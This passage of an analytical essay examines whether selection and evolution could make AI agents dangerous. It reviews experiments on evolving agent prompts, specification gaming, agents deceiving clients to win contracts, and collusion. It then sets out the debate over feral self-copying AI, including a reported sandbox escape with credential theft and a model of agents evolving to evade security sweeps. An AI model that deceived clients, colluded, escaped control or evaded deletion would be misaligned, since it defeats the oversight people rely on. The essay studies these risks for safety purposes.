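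The proposed explanation is plausible for some loopholes. Evolution strategies favour weights whose slightly altered neighbours also score well on average, so a trick would do badly if it needed very precise weights but well if it survived small changes. Falling over, for example, worked for tall creatures of many shapes, and copying the right answers from memory would work for many kernels. Qiu and colleagues say they still need direct evidence for their explanation of why the two methods behave differently.

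### A market where agents go bankrupt

In all these searches, a person defined a score for the task. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, instead let agents earn and spend money. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. The first agents had variations of a two-sentence prompt asking for a numeric answer. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers compared three conditions, with ten runs of each:

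- **Accuracy condition:** a wrong answer cost 500 units, and tokens were free. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)
- **Token condition:** each token that an agent wrote cost 1 unit, and wrong answers cost nothing.
- **Neutral condition:** there was no money, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round.

In the two markets, an agent disappeared when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked Claude to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". In the neutral condition, any agent could be the parent. Lewontin's three conditions hold in both markets because prompts vary, new agents inherit them, and the behavior a prompt produces affects how many descendants it leaves.

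The agents never learned the payment rules or whether their answers were right, and they remembered nothing from one round to the next. Claude did not know the rules either when it rewrote the prompts. The populations still adapted, even though no agent could plan to save money.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Average number of the 20 founding lineages left |
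|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Selection was strong in the token condition. An agent that writes 309 tokens a round loses 209 units each time, so it has 164 left after four rounds and goes bankrupt in the fifth. An agent that writes 160 tokens loses 60 units a round and lasts until the seventeenth. Only an agent that writes 100 or fewer can survive indefinitely.

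In the accuracy condition, an agent gains 100 units for a right answer and loses 400 for a wrong one, so it breaks even if it is right 80% of the time. At 37% accuracy it loses an average of 215 units a round, about as much as at the start of the token condition, but at 94% accuracy it gains 70. The typical agent was profitable by the end of the accuracy condition but not the token condition, which probably helps explain why the token condition had more bankruptcies, about two a round compared with 0.74. In eight of the ten token runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

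The wording of the surviving prompts explains the results. In the accuracy condition, they contained phrases such as "Double-check your calculations". In the token condition, one prompt described the agent as "a silent calculator" and another contained the phrase "Silence is mandatory".

In the neutral control, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without any selection. This rise was statistically significant before Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for running 12 tests (p = 0.039), but not after (p = 0.117). Claude may tend to write more elaborate prompts, which lead to longer and better answers. If so, part of the improvement in the accuracy condition came from biased mutations. Selection in the token condition would have had to overcome the same bias, so the fall in accuracy from 37% to 10% would understate the effect of selection. A fairer comparison is between the final rounds, where accuracy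 was 10% in the token condition and 67% in the neutral one.

By the usual definition, the fall in accuracy is specification gaming, because agents that collect 100 units for a cheap wrong answer are gaming the market, even though none of them is trying to. Pilgrim and colleagues hesitate to call it that, because they specified no reward function and told the agents nothing about payment. But Sims's creatures were not told how he scored them either. The payment rule acted as a fitness function because it decided which prompts had descendants, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept that their design resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function.

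### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in the token condition even though selection did not reward wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more tokens were also more accurate (r = 0.82). The researchers had switched off the model's extended thinking, so it could work through a multiplication only by writing out the steps. Prompts that prevented this saved tokens but led to wrong answers. Accuracy was therefore a correlated trait, one that changes under selection because it is linked to the trait being selected.

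Biologists have an equation for this, which Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold used in an influential 1983 paper on measuring selection:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the change in the average of each trait over one generation, and β measures how strongly selection acts on each trait directly. G is a table of the heritable variation in each trait and of how far the traits vary together. With token use as trait 1 and accuracy as trait 2, the equation becomes:

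Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂

In the token condition, accuracy has no direct effect on survival, so β₂ = 0 and the second line reduces to Δz₂ = G₂₁β₁. Selection for fewer tokens makes β₁ negative. If agents that inherit a tendency to write more also inherit a tendency to be more accurate, G₂₁ is positive and accuracy falls.

For example, suppose that we measure both traits in units that make their heritable variances equal to 1, and that their covariance is 0.8.

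| What selection favours | β₁ (tokens) | β₂ (accuracy) | Change in token use | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tokens | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Higher accuracy | 0 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Fewer tokens, and just enough accuracy to keep it steady | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.18 | 0 |

Judging by the last row, rewarding accuracy as well could be a remedy, but token use would then fall only about a third as fast. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that rewards both traits, though they suggest it as a follow-up.

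These numbers are only an illustration. The researchers measured how closely the two traits varied together in the agents' behaviour, not in what the agents passed on to their descendants. The equation also assumes that mutations have no preferred direction, so it predicts no change in the neutral condition, where biased mutations may well have raised accuracy.

This correlation was easy to predict, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose the task because researchers already knew about it. Other correlations are harder to foresee. Pilgrim and colleagues cite the 2025 discovery that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave much more broadly. A company that chose agents only for their low cost could change other traits without noticing, especially in work that nobody checks. Customers who do check the answers would probably stop paying for agents that are right 10% of the time.

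The experiment shows that selection can change the behaviour of language-model agents quickly, but not how often this happens outside a laboratory. It is reported in a preprint and covers one model and one kind of arithmetic problem. The researchers used a pilot to adjust the mutation instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The agents never traded or communicated, and they didn't copy themselves. The researchers' program copied them according to a fixed rule, so the experiment was closer to selective breeding than to an open ecosystem.

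### Selection or self-revision?

Researchers also use the word "evolution" for agents that revise their own behaviour. Dong and colleagues count a system as self-evolving if the changes it accepts carry over into later versions. That can happen in a single agent, whereas natural selection needs a population in which some members leave more descendants than others.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that compete for contracts. Each agent has a private profile of its real abilities and costs, but the client, another language model, sees only what the agents say. An auditing model then compares their statements with the profiles. After one bidding session, an agent reflects on it and rewrites its own instructions. No agent dies or leaves offspring, and the instructions are revised only once.

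Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Their experiment could not establish this, because it had no population in which an alternative could spread. Deception was also common from the start. When the instructions didn't mention it, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before the revision and in 90% to 98% afterwards.

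GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the revision, while its false claims per session rose only from 3.46 to 3.92, so more persuasive writing could account for much of the improvement. Agents guided towards honesty could win too. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract with this guidance, although the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session from it. The experiment is better evidence that these models readily mislead clients to win than that evolution made them do it.

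In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the agents change only because their prompts include a growing record of past choices and rewards. In one test, a model could solve mathematics problems directly or use a coding tool, which reduced its reward by an extra 0.5 units. A right answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 on a hard one.

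The researchers gave models up to five easy problems and then tested them on hard ones. One model, trained to use the tool when appropriate, used it on 57.3% of hard problems with no easy ones beforehand and on 17.2% after five. Its accuracy on the hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. This failure looks more like a bad habit learned from easy problems than the loss of concern for human interests that the word "alignment" might suggest.

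Another of their tests comes closer to selection. Eight agents decide whether to collude, and each sees what the others did in earlier rounds. If enough collude, each colluder's capital grows by 20%; otherwise it shrinks by 20%. In one run where success required four colluders, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight, early failures reduced collusion, often almost to zero. Strategies spread through imitation, but the agents considered likely payoffs before choosing, and the same eight agents remained throughout.

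| Experiment | What changes | What makes a change last | Selection among agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code | High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents | Yes, though the archive also keeps weaker agents |
| Simulated market (Pilgrim and colleagues) | The population's system prompts | Bankrupt agents disappear, and profitable ones leave descendants | Yes |
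| Bidding for contracts (Ying and colleagues) | An agent's own instructions | The agent rewrites them after a session | No |
| Mathematics with a tool (Han and colleagues) | The record in an agent's prompt | New results join the record automatically | No |
| Collusion (Han and colleagues) | A record that all the agents share | Agents imitate what worked | No, although strategies spread |

Agents under selection can become more or less cooperative, depending on the model they are based on. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents could donate to one another. The more successful half survived each generation and gave advice to the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed inconsistently with Gemini 1.5 and decreased with GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral condition, so biased changes to the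 strategies, rather than selection, might explain some of these results.

The two processes need different precautions. A developer could stop the drift in the mathematics test by clearing the agent's record, or prevent the revision in the bidding test by fixing its instructions. Neither would have helped in the simulated market, where every agent already had fixed instructions and no memory. Because only the mix of agents was changing, testing each agent when it was created would not have revealed the change. A developer would have had to monitor the accuracy of the whole population or change what the market paid for.

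## Could natural selection make AI systems dangerous?

In the simulated market, agents that gave short, wrong answers took over because of how the market paid, although nobody wanted wrong answers. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces could have a similar effect on AI systems in the real world, with far worse results. His argument goes roughly like this:

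1. AI systems will vary, because users will adapt them to different jobs and give them different limits.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate what already works.
3. Some systems will spread more than others.
4. Natural selection will therefore act on AI systems.
5. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the conditions that sometimes favour altruism are unlikely to hold between AI systems and people.
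6. Competition will weaken people's efforts to select for safety instead.
7. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish, and if they are also more capable than people, people could lose control of their future.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, which are easy to meet. Even when engineers train a model from scratch, they usually reuse earlier designs and data, and Hendrycks counts this as enough resemblance between successive models.

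Selection might favour selfish agents. If one company tells its agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught, the rival's agents have more options and do better whenever breaking the law would help them and go unnoticed. An agent that is inconvenient to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, and an agent can win customers by only seeming useful.

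Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation to show that none of this depends on biology. The equation gives the change in the average of any trait over one generation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies a system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures selection, and the second measures how copies differ from their originals.

Suppose half of all agents break the law when they can get away with it, and each leaves 1.2 copies for every copy a law-abiding agent leaves. Selection raises the lawbreakers' share from 50% to 54.5%. But if developers retrain the copies and remove the habit from a tenth of those that would have inherited it, the second term is −5.5 percentage points, and the share falls to 49.1%. If they removed it from a sixth of those copies, the lawbreakers' share would shrink from any starting point, as long as law-abiding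 agents never acquired the habit.

So Lewontin's conditions don't determine whether a trait will become more or less common. In this example, the outcome depends on whether developers can find the habit and whether competition leaves them willing to remove it. Hendrycks expects competition to make them unwilling. He points out that developers moved from chess programs with rules that anyone could inspect to neural networks that nobody fully understands, because the networks performed better. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the systems became more selfish.

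Hendrycks also defines selfish behaviour broadly, as behaviour that spreads a thing's own information, with or without intent and often at the expense of others. He says that an AI system that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. A combine harvester would be selfish too, since it replaced farm workers and manufacturers then built more of them. Yet he concludes that selfish AI systems will have no motivation to cooperate with people, a much stronger claim than the definition supports.

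### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Hendrycks's examples of selfishness include lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that leave their eggs in other birds' nests. Nobody chose which of these animals would breed. Dog breeders, however, have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so many breeds are meek and obedient, although they too evolved by selection.

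Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve. This seems right, and it undermines the inference that selfish AI systems will prevail because selection will act on them.

A population is called domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Today's AI systems are domesticated by this standard. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

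Competition doesn't necessarily make a domesticated technology more dangerous either. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it and accidents were expensive. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because an air crash kills the airline's own customers and is widely reported. If a company's AI agents quietly cheated other people, its customers might never find out, or might not mind.

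Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI system might work out what people are selecting for and hide its real aims. They answer that only an already selfish system would do this, so the objection is circular. That is a good reply if the hiding is deliberate, but Ofria's Avida programs evolved to stop copying during his tests without having any aims to hide. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine project also defeated a detector, even though people had defined the score and controlled the copying. People who breed AI systems get systems that pass their tests, which may not be the systems they want.

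Charles Darwin described a kind of selection between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which he called unconscious selection. People favour some animals over others and so change the breed without planning to. Much of the selection on AI systems may work this way. A company that keeps whichever version of a chatbot people use most could select for flattery without intending to. Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's category, but their argument is less reassuring about unconscious selection than about deliberate breeding.

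They agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems competing over many generations would be dangerous. But they add that systems that escape human control need not undergo blind selection, since capable ones might plan their own development. This would remove the Darwinian reason to expect selfishness, but it would not make people much safer, because the systems' plans might ignore human interests.

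### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, draws a similar distinction but reaches a more worrying conclusion. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They contrast breeder settings, where people control reproduction, with ecosystem settings, where nobody does. They argue that selfish copying in ecosystem settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception. Tierra is an example, although Ray kept it inside a simulated computer.

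They also argue that a breeder setting can turn into an ecosystem, partly because control is imperfect. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any imperfect control on reproduction will select most strongly for traits that get around it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

In a simple model, selection quickly spreads a trait that helps AI agents avoid deletion. Suppose that a million self-copying agents are loose, and that one has an inherited trait that hides it from a security sweep. Each sweep deletes 99.9% of the visible agents, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. Hidden agents make up about 0.1% of the population after the first sweep, half after the second and 99.9% after the third. If each sweep deleted only half of the visible agents, hidden ones would need about 20 sweeps to reach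 half of the population.

Strong control is still better than weak control if it comes early. If hidden agents arise once in a million copies, a population of 1,000 would probably contain none, and a single sweep would leave about one agent alive. Control doesn't have to be perfect either. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) notes that smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated. Vaccinators did this without reaching everybody, because each case eventually led to fewer than one new case on average and the virus didn't evolve a way around the vaccine first.

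Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also worry that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help the systems deceive people and escape. In the terms of the previous section, loss of control could be a correlated trait. Farmers, they argue, selected animals and plants for traits that have no bearing on human control, such as the taste of milk.

Boudry answers that developers have improved chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. This comparison doesn't address the concern, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can write code and use other computers has many more ways to use its ability to escape. Dog breeding offers a stronger reply. Breeders selected for tameness itself, not only for harmless traits, and AI developers can similarly reject disobedient systems. Whether that is enough depends on how closely ability and disobedience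 are linked and how well developers can detect disobedience.

The two sides also disagree about models whose weights anyone can download. Users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify these models, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than animal breeding. A company may select for obedience, but a platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal may select for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, and he thinks such variety makes it less likely that every AI system will become selfish.

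Boudry is right that selection by many people isn't blind. But if criminals keep breeding agents to evade security software, the agents will get better at evading it, whatever we call the process. He says the harm would still come from human intentions, as it does with addictive cigarettes. Those intentions matter for assigning blame, but not for predicting how hard the agents would be to stop if they escaped the criminals' control.

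Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that central human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete". Nobody could now have such control over every AI system, because people already have copies of many models on their own computers. A rule against releasing agents that copy themselves would be much easier to state, and Boudry supports one.

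### The dispute in July 2026

Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary that PNAS published in July 2026, with a reply from Müller and colleagues. By then both sides agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and that human-level intelligence was the wrong threshold to watch for, but they disagreed about how close the danger was.

Boudry thinks that even the most advanced current methods are still domestication. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the programming tests that largely decide which agents have offspring, and that none of the agents reproduce in the wild. This is a fair description of the system, even though its agents rewrite their own code.

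Müller and colleagues answer that breeding can go wrong too. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and could miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it, yet 100 million real tasks would produce about 100 disasters. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a dangerous dog can bite only the people near it, whereas every copy of a faulty model has the same fault. Müller and colleagues have the stronger argument, although it concerns the limits of testing more than evolution, and would apply equally to a model with no evolutionary history.

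Müller and colleagues also argue that deception could give AI systems leverage over people, which might help the systems gain the ability to copy themselves with inherited differences. Boudry denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's false eyespots affect how many descendants it has, but he says a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend at all on whether it deceives anyone. That claim is too strong, because people are more likely to keep using, and developers to build on, a model that convinces them it has done good work, even if it hasn't. The effect is probably weak, because commercial models have had few generations and developers try to remove deception when they find it. However, Müller and colleagues don't explain how leverage over a person would lead to copying with inherited variation, which is the most important step in their argument.

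Their evidence on self-copying is more direct. They cite the tests at Fudan University and the 2026 report of unauthorised copying, in which language models exploited weaknesses in other computers. They describe this as "not yet a consequence of evolution", which is accurate, because selection needs differences between copies, and exact copies have none. But an agent that can break into computers and install copies has overcome a major obstacle to an ecosystem setting.

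Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that if some experts think society might collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

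Boudry objects that this kind of caution ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for avoidable deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power, and for the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

The Rio wording fits Boudry's position better than Müller and colleagues suggest, because nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without considering its costs. Their version would also let the most pessimistic expert determine policy. But the objection is weak against a narrow ban on releasing self-copying agents, which would not burden most users. Restricting everyone's ability to modify and share models would be a much greater burden and would need better evidence.

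### Harm without selfishness

Much of this dispute concerns whether AI systems would become selfish. Ramsey and Tao (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026) argue that selfishness is not the source of the danger. Two examples support this view. The rabies virus manipulates the animals it infects, though it has no intelligence or concern for itself. In the simulated market, the agents that spread were useless to anyone who needed correct answers, but it would be odd to call them selfish.

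Evolving machines might not need much intelligence to cause harm. *Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant damage, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do. Such robots would be unselfish towards one another, but their cooperation could make them more dangerous to people.

Müller and his co-authors also suggest that reproduction alone could cause harm. AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually take resources that people need, much as a plant that overruns a lake harms the fish. The argument holds only if nothing limits the system's growth first, and AI systems currently depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A population of AI systems that damaged the economy badly enough would also damage its own supply of computers.

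Boudry finds it reassuring that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is reasonable as long as AI systems depend on people. If machines could one day maintain themselves, they would be more like competitors than parasites, and competitors sometimes drive one another extinct. Boudry acknowledges that humans wiped out several large mammals, but argues that feral AI systems would face domesticated AI systems on the human side.

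A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out in a comment that feral dogs still wag their tails and have many other traits that people bred into their ancestors. Escaped AI systems would likewise begin with whatever habits their developers had given them. Those habits might last a long time if they didn't hinder copying, but selection would tend to remove an inclination to stop when asked.

### The precedent of computer viruses

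Self-copying software has been spreading without its targets' consent for decades, both as viruses and as worms, which need no host program to spread across networks. Neither has produced anything like the evolution in Tierra. Boudry calls viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI. They sometimes gain a temporary advantage, but defenders update their software long before every computer is infected. He expects the same kind of arms race with feral agents.

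Most computer viruses hardly evolve, so this record is less reassuring than it seems. Boudry and Friederich themselves class viruses as a marginal case, because these programs copy themselves without any source of variation. Some viruses change their own code to avoid detection, but only because people designed them to, and random changes would usually break them.

Bodmer argued that computers could not evolve into humanity's successors unless they could replicate unaided and keep getting better at it. AI agents might do both. Computer viruses come fairly close to replicating unaided once someone has released them, but they don't get better at it by themselves.

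| | Computer viruses and worms | Self-copying AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Source of useful changes | Mostly programmers | Agents could use a language model to rewrite their own instructions and code |
| New ways into computers | Mostly those that a programmer has built in | Agents could look for weaknesses themselves |
| What a copy needs | Often a few thousand bytes, and an ordinary computer | A large model and a powerful processor, or access to a model that a company can cut off |
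| Who opposes it | Security staff and their software | The same, with help from AI systems that people control |

The third row favours the defenders. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes, about 7 million times as much as a 4,000-byte virus, so copying it takes longer and is easier to notice. But the inherited differences could be much smaller than the model. In the simulated market, for example, every agent used the same model, and selection acted only on short prompts.

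The record of computer viruses therefore supports only the conclusion that copying alone doesn't lead to open-ended adaptation. We can learn little from it about copying combined with changes that often work, because computer viruses have never had both.

Neither side in the PNAS exchange claims that any population of AI systems is already reproducing with inherited variation outside human control. But a reader commenting on Boudry's later essay argued that an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, or isolated environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The reader wrote that the agents stole credentials and used a swarm of short-lived sandboxes to evade detection, and called this functional self-preservation and replication.

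The incident is strong evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of agents, but it isn't evidence of evolution. Evolution would require agents to make altered copies of themselves, with inherited differences that affected which copies survived. Agents can spread an attack across many temporary sandboxes without leaving any such copies.

### People and AI as one individual

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers a different possibility, in which people and AI systems merge instead of competing. In biology, a major evolutionary transition is the formation of a new kind of individual from formerly separate ones. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) reports seven or eight such transitions in nearly 4 billion years. In one, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, two microbes fused to form the kind of complex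 cell that makes up animals and plants.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey argues that a similar transition would require surprisingly little. People and their AI devices would have to keep adapting to each other in ways that affected how many children people had. Parents would also have to pass these interactions on, which they could do by copying the contents of their devices to their children's devices. Selection could then act on each person and device together.

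Rainey has since developed the idea with Michael Hochberg. They note that AI systems already influence people's choice of partner, careers and access to education, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service. In a possible future, people would supply energy and reproduction, while AI would handle information.

Selection on these combinations would probably not be strong. Families would have to differ in their AI systems for long enough to affect how many descendants they had. But people can replace an AI system many times in one human generation, and if one family's assistant works unusually well, other families can copy it. The advantage would then spread without anyone having more children. Rainey's mechanism would work better if families kept their systems private and passed them down to their children.

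Such a merger would also be dangerous in a different way from an escape. People might come to rely on AI for memory and decisions until they could no longer manage without it, even if no system deceived anyone or broke out of a laboratory. However, ordinary habit could create that dependence long before natural selection had any effect.

### Thresholds for evolvability

To prevent an ecosystem setting, a regulator would need a way to recognise one. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to enforce without measurable limits. They recommend that developers assess five properties of the whole system, which includes the software around the model. The table applies them to three experiments.

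| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Simulated market | Self-copying tests at Fudan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates new copies or instances by itself | Only within a search that researchers control | No, the researchers' program does | Yes, usually when told to, but in one scenario without an explicit instruction |
| Keeps and passes on changes | Yes, in its code | Yes, in its prompts | It could, but the goal was an exact copy |
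| Produces variation | Yes, agents edit their own code | Yes, Claude rewrites the prompts | None required |
| Faces selection | Yes, through test scores | Yes, through bankruptcy and profit | No |
| Can act on its surroundings | Yes, by running commands and editing files | No | Yes, on a second machine that researchers supplied |

Each of the five properties is present in at least one experiment, but no experiment combines them all outside human control. Assessing them together is therefore more informative than testing any one alone. Selection by itself would be a poor warning sign, because Rana and Singh count market performance and user engagement as selection pressures, and almost every commercial product faces those.

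In a system called Continual Harness, an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during one long run. It has persistence and variation, but a single agent isn't a population. It would need to leave copies that competed before natural selection could act on it.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent, covering prompts, memories, tools, merged models and the systems that reward the agents. These records would help with changes like the one in the simulated market, where the mix of agents changed without any single agent changing. They would be less useful against a criminal who released agents and kept no records.

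Rana and Singh propose rules for release decisions, such as no unsupervised self-deployment and no acquisition of cloud computers without human involvement. They also ask for shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. These rules are clear enough to audit, but most are prohibitions rather than measurements, and they set no limit on how much variation or selection is acceptable.

Regulators could try to measure the average number of working copies an agent makes before somebody deletes it. If that number stays below 1, the population dies out, as smallpox did, unless a variant that copies itself more successfully appears first. Evaluations of self-replication already estimate how often agents can complete the steps of copying themselves. To estimate the average number of copies, researchers would also have to measure how quickly defenders find the copies and whether the surviving copies pass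 on whatever helped them hide.
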